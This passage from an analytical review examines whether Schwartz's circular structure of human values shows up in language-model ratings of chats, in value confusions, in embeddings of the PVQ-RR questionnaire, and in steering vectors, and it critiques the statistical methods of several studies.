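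The model also rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, but tradition in only 18% and universalism in 21%. Of the 45 pairs of values, 17 include tradition or universalism, so the correlations for those pairs come from at most about a fifth of the conversations. If tradition and universalism come up independently, only about 220 conversations have a rating for both. People may also mention tradition mainly when they have strong feelings about it, so the conversations with a rating for tradition may not be typical.

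### Could the rater have produced the order?

Koo and colleagues instructed Gemma to act as a psychology assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory, and gave it a definition of each value. They describe the ten ratings as independent, but they prompted the model for all ten in one reply, so its earlier ratings can influence the later ones.

Even a small amount of mixing between values could produce correlations like those in the table. Suppose the evidence for each of the ten values varies independently from one conversation to the next, so that the conversations themselves contain no circle. The rater scores each value by the evidence for it, plus 0.15 times the evidence for each neighbour, minus 0.10 times the evidence for the opposite value. Each score then has a variance of

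1 + 2 × 0.15² + 0.10² = 1.055

Each neighbour's score includes a little of the other value's evidence, so the two scores share evidence in two ways. Their covariance is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, and their correlation is 0.30/1.055, or 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.02, 0.00, −0.03 and −0.19 for distances 2 to 5. The results for neighbours (0.28) and opposites (−0.19) match the pooled figures almost exactly, but those for distances 2 and 4 are too close to zero. To correct them, the rater would also have to add a little of the evidence for values two steps away and subtract a little of the evidence for values four steps away.

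In an example from the paper, Gemma tended to rate tradition and conformity 1 when someone decided to put off work, treating that one decision as evidence against both values, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to report no data. Tradition and conformity have the highest correlation of all the pairs reported.

Gemma generally tended to treat a lack of evidence about a value as opposition to it. In tests on the team's own chats, 38% of Gemma's ratings were 1, compared with 3.4% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 had found no evidence either way in about 70% of the cases Gemma rated 1. A clearer prompt reduced Gemma's share of 1s to 20%. The team also asked the model how much evidence it had for each rating and gave weakly supported ratings less weight in each person's profile, but doesn't mention these weights when describing the correlation analysis.

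The order of the list is another possible cause. The paper lists its definitions in the circle's order, from self-direction to universalism, so nine of the ten pairs of neighbours on the circle are also next to each other in the list. If a model's rating of one value tends to carry over to the next, these neighbours will correlate regardless of their meaning. The exception is universalism and self-direction, which are at opposite ends of the list. Their correlation would be a useful check, and it isn't among the four highest.

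In the tests on the team's own chats, twelve models ranked the ten values similarly for a given chat, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This agreement doesn't settle whether the order comes from the chats or from the models, because all twelve may have learned Schwartz's theory from similar training text and could therefore share a tendency to mix neighbouring values.

### Do models confuse neighbouring values?

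There is good evidence that real models, like the invented rater, mix neighbouring values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. Two other models had chosen the reference labels, and the set included only texts on which both agreed. The tested models received the names of the values without definitions and returned their three best guesses in order.

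Twenty models gave enough usable answers for the analysis. Their first guess was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their three guesses 89.2% of the time. The 6,153 wrong first guesses clustered near the right value.

| Wrong answers that fell on | Observed | Expected from each model's habits |
|---|---|---|
| a neighbour of the right value | 50.9% | 24.4% |
| the opposite value | 6.4% | 10.8% |

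The expected figures account for some models' overuse of certain labels. Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers without changing how many errors it made on each true value or how many times it wrongly gave each label.

When a model wrongly chose a neighbour of the right value on the circle, it ranked the right value second or third in 87.5% of cases, compared with 47.2% for other errors. This suggests that models often detect both values in the text but don't reliably rank the right one first. A model asked to rate all ten values would probably give both a high score.

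Some of these texts may express two values. Two people labelled every text using a guide to the definitions, and they chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. But ambiguity can't explain all of the models' confusions, because on the 611 texts where both people agreed with the reference label, the models' accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.6%, and all eight of the confusions that recurred across models remained. The study doesn't report whether the people's disagreements were also between neighbouring values, which would show how closely the models' confusions resemble human ones.

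Distance around the circle helps explain which values the models confuse, but it is the same in both directions, so it doesn't predict which value they will mistake for the other. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. They typically reduced concern for everyone to kindness between individuals. They also labelled 16.5% of conformity texts as security, but only 1.9% of security texts as conformity. Here they replaced a rule with the safety it was meant to bring. The models confused only stimulation and hedonism about equally in both directions (18.2% and 14.5%).

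Chetvergov and colleagues stress that 55.5% of the errors crossed from one higher-order group to another, but wrong answers picked at random would do so about 82% of the time, counting hedonism as openness. The errors still distorted the profile, overstating openness by 4.9 percentage points and understating conservation by 3.0.

These results don't measure the mixing in *Value Faces*. Definitions of the values might reduce it, and models differ considerably. Gemma 4 26B, a newer relative of the model that rated the chats, was the most accurate in the study at 85.9%, and most of the recurring confusions were comparatively rare in its answers. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of universalism texts as benevolence. The study's prompt also listed the values in circular order, which may explain some of the confusions between neighbouring values.

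### A true circle against a shuffled one

If the values in texts follow the circle, knowing the circle should help a program detect them. *Beyond Independent Labels* tested this on about 74,000 English sentences labeled for the nineteen values. The program was a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, trained to estimate the probability that a sentence expresses each value. One control repeated each test with the values in a random order around the circle. Another replaced the circle with a table of how often values occurred together in the training sentences.

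The first test trained the model with a penalty for giving probability to values far from the right ones on the circle. Detection accuracy, measured by macro-F1 (an average over the nineteen values that runs from 0 to 1), was 0.293 without the penalty, 0.296 with the true circle and 0.295 with the shuffled one. The shuffled circle also reduced the average distance of the errors at least as much as the true circle did. Any benefit from the penalty therefore didn't depend on Schwartz's order.

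The second test left the trained model alone and changed how the program turned probabilities into labels. Normally it accepts every value whose probability passes a threshold. The new method compares whole sets of labels and picks the one with the highest score:

score = total evidence for the labels + bonus for nearby pairs − 0.2 for each opposed pair

A label's evidence is the amount by which its log-odds exceed those of its threshold. The bonus is at most 0.1 per pair and applies to values one or two steps apart, while opposed pairs are at least eight steps apart. The adjustments are small enough that, with a threshold of 0.50, a value needs a probability of only about 0.55 for the program to add it after accepting one opposed value. The method changed the labels of only 2.45% of sentences.

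| Method | Macro-F1 | Departure from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thresholds | 0.2934 | 0.563 |
| Co-occurrence table | 0.2935 | 0.563 |
| Shuffled circle | 0.2935 | 0.563 |
| True circle | 0.2943 | 0.548 |

The last column is the study's own composite measure, which combines how often wrong labels fall opposite the right ones, how often they fall nearby, and how confusions change with distance. Only the true circle reduced this measure noticeably, and the difference from both controls was significant in all five training runs.

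*Beyond Independent Labels* correctly concludes that the gain comes from Schwartz's order itself, but the measure of that gain uses the same order. A program that avoids pairing values opposed on Schwartz's circle will naturally score better on this measure than one that avoids random pairs. The comparison shows that the method works as intended, but it doesn't show that the sentences follow the circle.

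Accuracy against the human labels would be better evidence, but on that measure the true circle had no significant advantage over the shuffled one in any run. This is only weak evidence against the circle, because the test had little chance of detecting an advantage. Only about 6% of the test sentences express more than one value, and the researchers chose settings that would keep accuracy nearly constant.

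The same study shows that describing the circle to a model can change its ratings. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled the sentences under two prompts. Both defined the nineteen values, but one also gave their circular order and advised against pairing distant values unless the sentence clearly expressed both. With that addition, the labels' departure from the circle fell from 0.576 to 0.563, but their agreement with the human labels didn't improve (F1 went from 0.243 to 0.240). The effect is small, and the *Value Faces* prompt didn't describe the circle. But a model that already knows the theory may adjust its ratings without such advice.

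### What human ratings could add

Koo and colleagues did not ask other people to rate the chats because that would have exposed private messages to strangers, who would also have lacked the history needed to interpret them. In one chat, what looked like threatening religious language came from photographs and a private joke about *The Exorcist*.

Before seeing any results, each participant answered up to ten questions about whether they showed more of a given value towards one person or group than towards another. Excluding neutral answers, the participants and the model agreed on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time. The questions covered the largest differences the model had found, so agreement on a typical difference would probably be lower.

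This check supports the model's ratings of single values, but not the correlations between them. A model that raised its stimulation rating whenever a chat showed signs of hedonism could still be right about which friend brings out more of each value. If the participants had rated all ten values for every chat, the team could have calculated the same correlations from those ratings and compared them with the model's.

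Earlier work also compares models with human raters one value at a time. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model rated 4,503 posts from X (formerly Twitter) that at least four people had rated. Its typical error against the human consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for an individual person. That is a good result for single values, but a model can be close to the consensus on average and still make the same mistake on two neighbouring values in the same post, which raises the correlation between those values.

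Human ratings have problems of their own. Those posts came from a dataset by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, for which 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts on the nineteen values. For a given post, two people's ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.201. The correlation between a person and GPT-4o was lower still, at 0.165. (Most ratings were zero, and in that situation a rank correlation can be low even when two people nearly agree.)

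For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly people held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. If people project their values onto what they read, and those values follow the circle's order, their ratings could follow it too, even if the values expressed in the posts don't.

The rating procedure would also complicate a test of the circle on these data. To save time, raters first marked broad groups of values, then saw the narrower values only in the groups they had marked. If a rater did not mark a group, all its values were recorded as absent, so values in the same group would correlate partly because of the procedure. Epstein and colleagues do not test circular order, and they leave measures based on distance around the circle for future work.

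### Separating the authors from the rater

Several changes to the *Value Faces* procedure would help to show where the order comes from.

| Change | What it would remove | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one value per request | Influence of one rating on the next | One remark counted as evidence for two values |
| Shuffle the list of values each time | Effects of list position | Knowledge of the theory |
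| Replace the names with neutral labels and plain definitions | Cues from Schwartz's terms | Overlap between the definitions |
| Have different people rate different values | The model's knowledge of the theory, and any one rater's projection | Shared ideas about what the values mean |

None of these removes every link due to meaning, and some of those links belong in the data. A message about a wild party, for example, expresses both pleasure and excitement. Raters can be right to find both in it, but their ratings would then reflect what the activity involves as much as what the message's author cares about.

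A more direct control would use artificial conversations. A researcher could start with texts that people agree express a single value, such as the 611 that both annotators confirmed in the confusion study. For each conversation, the researcher would toss a coin for each of the ten values to decide whether to include a text expressing it, so the values would be unrelated by design. If the model's ratings still produced correlations of about 0.28 for neighbours and −0.19 for opposites, the rater alone could account for the *Value Faces* result at those two distances. If the correlations were close to zero at every distance, the order in the real chats would more probably come from the people who wrote them.

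## Is the circle present in a model's internal representations?

The circle is partly present. In the models tested so far, the directions that represent related values tend to be similar and those for opposed values tend to differ, but they match Schwartz's full order only loosely. Much of the same structure is already in the wording of the questionnaire.

A language model processes text as lists of numbers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. An embedding is one list that represents a whole sentence, and developers train embedding models to give sentences with similar meanings similar lists. A steering vector is a list that researchers add to the activations while a model runs, to push its output towards a trait or value. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they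 point in opposite directions.

Researchers can compare a model's vectors for every pair of values even if its questionnaire answers never vary and so provide no correlations. However, this comparison measures similarity of meaning or direction, not the model's priorities. For example, a model can have a clear direction for power and never recommend seeking it. The closest human evidence is therefore Coelho and colleagues' work on which values people judge to be alike, rather than surveys of what people care about.

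### How much of the circle is in the wording?

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used embedding models to test the text of the PVQ-RR itself. Their method, SQuID, has four steps:

1. Embed each of the 57 portraits, averaging the male and female wordings.
2. Average all 57 embeddings and subtract the result from each one.
3. Average the three portraits for each value.
4. Correlate the nineteen resulting lists with one another.

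Without the second step, almost no similarities were negative, because all the portraits share features such as the phrase "It is important to him". With it, the similarities for the 171 pairs of values correlated at 0.74 with the human correlations from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups, accounting for 55% of the variance. These figures come from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of five embedding models. Its embeddings of the three portraits for each value were also slightly more consistent than people's answers (an average alpha of 0.77, against 0.70).

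Pellert and colleagues then mapped the nineteen values and fitted their map to the human one. The table also includes rough disparities, converted in the same way as the earlier ones for the human groups.

| Embedding model | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis | Approximate disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
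| Jina | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The disparity is about 0.10 for a typical cultural group and about 0.2 for a map that gets only the four higher-order groups right. Even the best embedding map is therefore further from the human map than one with no order within those groups. The phrase "on par with human data" in the paper's title is fair for the agreement between portraits but not for the map.

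The worst result came from mpnet-personality, which its developers had trained on correlations between people's answers to personality items. That training apparently didn't help with questionnaires about values.

An embedding model doesn't answer the questionnaire, so these results can't reflect any priorities. They show how closely a respondent could reproduce the circle by giving similar marks to similar sentences. With value anchors, the chat models that Rozen and colleagues tested had disparities of 0.10 to 0.23, so they did better than Linq-Embed-Mistral does from the wording alone. But a stronger embedding model might do as well as they did. The PVQ-RR is also freely available online, and Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that both it and the theory may have been in the models' training data.

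### What does subtracting the average guarantee?

Subtracting the average embedding is the same as centring a survey in which each position in the embedding is a respondent and each portrait's number at that position is the respondent's rating. The constraint derived earlier therefore applies. If the nineteen value vectors have equal length, the average similarity between them must be −1/18, or about −0.06.

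An invented example shows how much this can change individual signs. It has four values in two pairs, and each value has an embedding of length 1.

| | Raw similarity | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two values in the same pair | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Two values in different pairs | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Any two values, if all are equally similar | 0.80 | −0.33 |

In the first two rows, subtraction turns a high similarity of 0.70 into a strongly negative one. This means only that values in different pairs are less alike than the average pair in this set, not that they are opposites in meaning. If the researcher added twenty sentences about the weather before taking the average, the similarities among all four values would probably become positive again.

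Subtraction makes every similarity negative even in the third row, which has no structure. It therefore guarantees some negative signs and fixes the average similarity, but it doesn't determine which pairs are negative. The correlation of 0.74 is better evidence than the signs, because lowering every similarity by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation.

The reported margin for that correlation, 0.66 to 0.80, is too narrow, because it treats the 171 pairs as independent.

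### Directions for values that a model expresses

Embeddings of portraits represent what the sentences mean. To find how a chat model represents *expressing* a value, researchers compare its activations for text that expresses the value with those for text that doesn't. The resulting vector captures any difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o for examples of text that did and didn't express the value of security. Words such as "digital" and "financial" were common only in the examples that did, so the vector would partly have represented computers and money. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were not among the other set's top 25. When the team asked for matched pairs that differed only in the value, this number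 fell to 8.

Such accidents can distort a test of the circle, because two values whose examples share a topic will have similar vectors whether or not the values are compatible.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 real user requests and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. For each value, the team took the average activations for answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. This gave an "intrinsic" vector from the uninstructed answers and a "prompted" vector from the instructed ones.

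The two vectors for each value partly overlapped, and the team split each pair into a shared direction and a direction along which the two differed. On a map of the ten shared directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, values from the same higher-order group lay near one another, and the map's two axes explained 72.5% of the variance. The ten difference directions did not group this way.

Han and colleagues also measured the fit to Schwartz's circle with a Procrustes R², which is one minus the disparity. Each cell gives the results for the shared directions, random directions, and shuffled value names, in that order.

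| Model | Four higher-order groups | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.23 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 / 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.17 |

The fit for the four groups does not seem strong compared with the baselines, although the paper calls it strong. Four points fit a circle fairly well in almost any arrangement. They also have only three distinct circular orders, so a label permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/3. The confidence intervals for the shared and random directions overlap in all three models, though only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

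With ten values, the fit is clearly better than for shuffled names, but in two of the three models it is almost the same as for random directions. Random directions have no connection with the names of the values, so they should score about as low as shuffled names. The paper doesn't explain why they score higher, so it is hard to say which baseline is right. Even a ten-value map with two halves and no order inside them would score about 0.42, well above any of these models.

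In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a value's vector raised that value's score on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.7 points (intrinsic) or 2.2 points (prompted) across five languages. So the vectors contain information about individual values, though their arrangement is only weak evidence for the circle.

### Twenty values and seven ways to steer

The most detailed test is by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*. They used the nineteen values plus universalism–objectivity, the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view, which they placed between tolerance and self-direction. Twenty evenly spaced values are 18° apart, so the predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is

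cos(k × 18°)

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The team built 26,428 examples, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and one that is neutral about it. Nearly all came from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The team turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting reason as the answer that expresses the value. Gemma 4 wrote the neutral answers.

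They sampled 200 examples per value and found a vector for each value with seven steering methods. Four of these, which the paper calls distribution-driven, start from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer:

- **CAA** averages the difference.
- **SAS** does the same after splitting the activations into many sparse features.
- **SphericalSteer** rotates activations towards the CAA direction.
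- **ODESteer** moves them in small steps towards the region where value-expressing answers lie.

The other three are trained on behaviour. **OPT** and **BiPO** adjust a vector until the model prefers the answer that expresses the value, and **COLD-Steer** estimates how one step of such training would shift the activations.

Before comparing the twenty vectors, the team subtracted their average from each. This again forces some similarities to be negative, but it also reduces a likely confound. People wrote most of the value-expressing answers and a model wrote the neutral ones, so every vector probably includes a difference between human and machine writing. Subtracting the average removes the part of that difference that all twenty share.

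The table gives the rank correlation between the observed and predicted similarities in Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows how much more often the steered base model chose the answer expressing the target value.

| Method | Base model | After instruction tuning | Accuracy gain, base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
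| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |

OPT changed the model's choices about as much as SAS did, but its vectors had almost none of the predicted arrangement. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that training on behaviour finds shortcuts. Many directions can make a model switch answers, and the training does not require related values to have similar directions.

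In Llama 3.1 8B, the split between the two kinds of method was similar, with CAA at 0.50 and the behaviour-trained methods between −0.05 and 0.11. But the behaviour-trained methods also steered this model much less well, gaining 6 to 8 points while CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gained 18 to 20. Weak or noisy vectors may therefore explain part of the difference in this model.

CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer all start from the same differences between the same pairs of answers, so their high scores are not three independent confirmations.

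### What does a correlation of 0.5 establish?

The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51, using a standard test that treats the 190 pairs of values as independent. But the correlation would almost certainly be significant in a label permutation test too. Shuffling the names of twenty values around an evenly spaced circle gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 0.51 is far outside the range expected by chance.

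Identifying the structure that produced it is harder. The next table gives the rank correlation that each of several noise-free structures would have with the predicted similarities.

| Structure of the twenty vectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full circle | 1.00 |
| Four groups of five, with opposite groups least alike and no order inside them | 0.80 |
| Two halves of ten, with no order inside them | 0.55 |
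| Only values split from the same original value are alike | 0.35 |

The last row is the least demanding. It requires only that different kinds of the same value, such as personal and societal security or the four kinds of universalism, resemble one another, and that all other pairs are equally similar. It includes no opposition and no circle, yet it scores higher than the best result after instruction tuning.

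Noise would lower every figure in the table, so the best observed correlation could come from a full circle measured with a lot of noise or from two halves measured with very little. Repeating the measurement could help distinguish these cases. The team extracted new vectors from 200 fresh examples per value, and the correlation with the theory stayed about the same (0.45 for SAS and 0.44 for CAA in Qwen3.5-9B). Comparing the old and new similarities directly would show how much of the pattern is noise, but the paper reports only how well each set matched the theory.

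Similarity between the vectors probably falls with distance even across the boundaries between groups, as the theory predicts. The evidence is another of the paper's measures, the rank correlation between the similarities and a simple hierarchy (same original value, same higher-order group, unrelated, and opposed). If the vectors formed only groups, they should match this hierarchy better than they match the circle. In the Qwen base model they matched it less well (0.39 for the hierarchy against 0.51 for the circle with SAS, and 0.34 against 0.46 with CAA).

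The figure of 0.51 comes from a comparison with an ideal circle, so applying the same measure to human correlations would show how far it is from a human result.

### Could the examples have produced the pattern?

The 9,324 arguments supplied 25,517 examples, about 2.7 values per argument, so the same argument can be an example for several values. If crowdworkers often give an argument both security labels, for example, the vectors for those two values will be similar partly because they come from the same text.

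To check this, Abootorabi and colleagues built a set of examples that used single-label arguments wherever possible. Some values had too few of these, so only about half the arguments in the set had one label. The table compares the rank correlations for this set with the original correlations and with those for a version in which a model reworded every question and answer.

| | Original | Reworded | Mostly single-label |
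|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, CAA | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SAS | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw activations | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAA | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAS | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Rewording changed little, so the pattern doesn't depend on exact words. It could still depend on topics, which rewording preserves.

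Reducing the number of shared labels lowered the correlations more, especially in Qwen. The team suggests that the drop partly reflects a different mix of examples, because the correlations for raw activations also fell. But raw activations come from the same arguments, so shared labels would raise their correlations too. The correlations might fall further in a fully single-label set. The gap between the two kinds of method remained in every check, so it is better supported than the size of the correlations.

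The paper also reports a test based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides six moral concerns into two families. With CAA, vectors from the same family were about 0.10 more similar than vectors from different families, while for the behaviour-trained methods the difference was between −0.03 and 0.03. This supports the contrast between methods, but a comparison of only two families can't show whether the order is circular.

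### Size, model family and instruction tuning

Within a model family, larger models matched the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1-billion and 12-billion versions of Gemma 3. Size mattered less across families. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41. All the models have open weights, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in frontier models.

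Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that newer model families arrange the values more faithfully. That conclusion depends partly on a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B with CAA, at 0.37, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, at 0.46. But elsewhere the paper gives 0.50 for the same Llama model and method, which would reverse the order of the two, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the correlation for every method in Qwen3.5-9B. The paper describes this as a drift away from the value structure learned in the original training. The evidence comes from one pair of models and uses short arguments rather than conversations, so tuning may have weakened the structure or changed where and how the model represents it. The three main models in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* were also instruction-tuned, and their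 ten values fitted the circle poorly. This is consistent with a drift but can't confirm one without a comparison to their base versions.

### Does steering one value affect its neighbours?

If the vectors follow the circle, steering a model towards one value should also change its answers on related values. The team steered towards each of the twenty values and measured the change in accuracy on the other nineteen, where accuracy is how often the model chose the answer expressing the tested value. This gave 380 results per method.

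Some vectors have stronger effects than others, and some values are easier to raise, so the team subtracted the average for each steered value and each tested value. The main score is the average of the remaining changes, each multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two values. It is high when steering towards a value raises its neighbours more than average and its opposites less.

The distribution-driven methods scored well on this measure, while the behaviour-trained ones scored close to zero. Another score measured whether the average change fell with distance around the circle, where 1 means it fell at every step.

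| Methods | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-driven | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Behaviour-trained | 0.08 to 0.20 | below 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, steering one value "correctly lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones". The adjusted scores can't show that opposing values are suppressed. Suppose steering raises accuracy by 10 points on neighbouring values and by 4 on opposed ones, with an average of 7. Subtracting the average turns these gains into +3 and −3, even though the model has moved towards the opposed values as well.

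The results by distance, like earlier averages of this kind, can't show the order within each half of the circle. Individual results are noisy too, because holding out 10% of the 200 examples leaves only 20 test questions for each value, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by 5 points. The team also split the examples separately for each value, so an argument with two labels could help build the vector for one value and then appear in the test for the other. This would inflate the effect on closely related values.

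Across the seven methods and two models, a method's main transfer score had a correlation of 0.84 with its match to the circle and 0.78 with its accuracy gain on the target value. With 14 cases, that difference is too small to show that the arrangement of the vectors predicts transfer better than their strength does.

Some link between arrangement and transfer is also close to automatic. If a model's choice on universalism depends on how far its activations lie along the universalism direction, adding the benevolence vector will change that choice roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two vectors. But the transfer test also shows that the directions affect the model's choices between written answers, which cosine similarities can't show.
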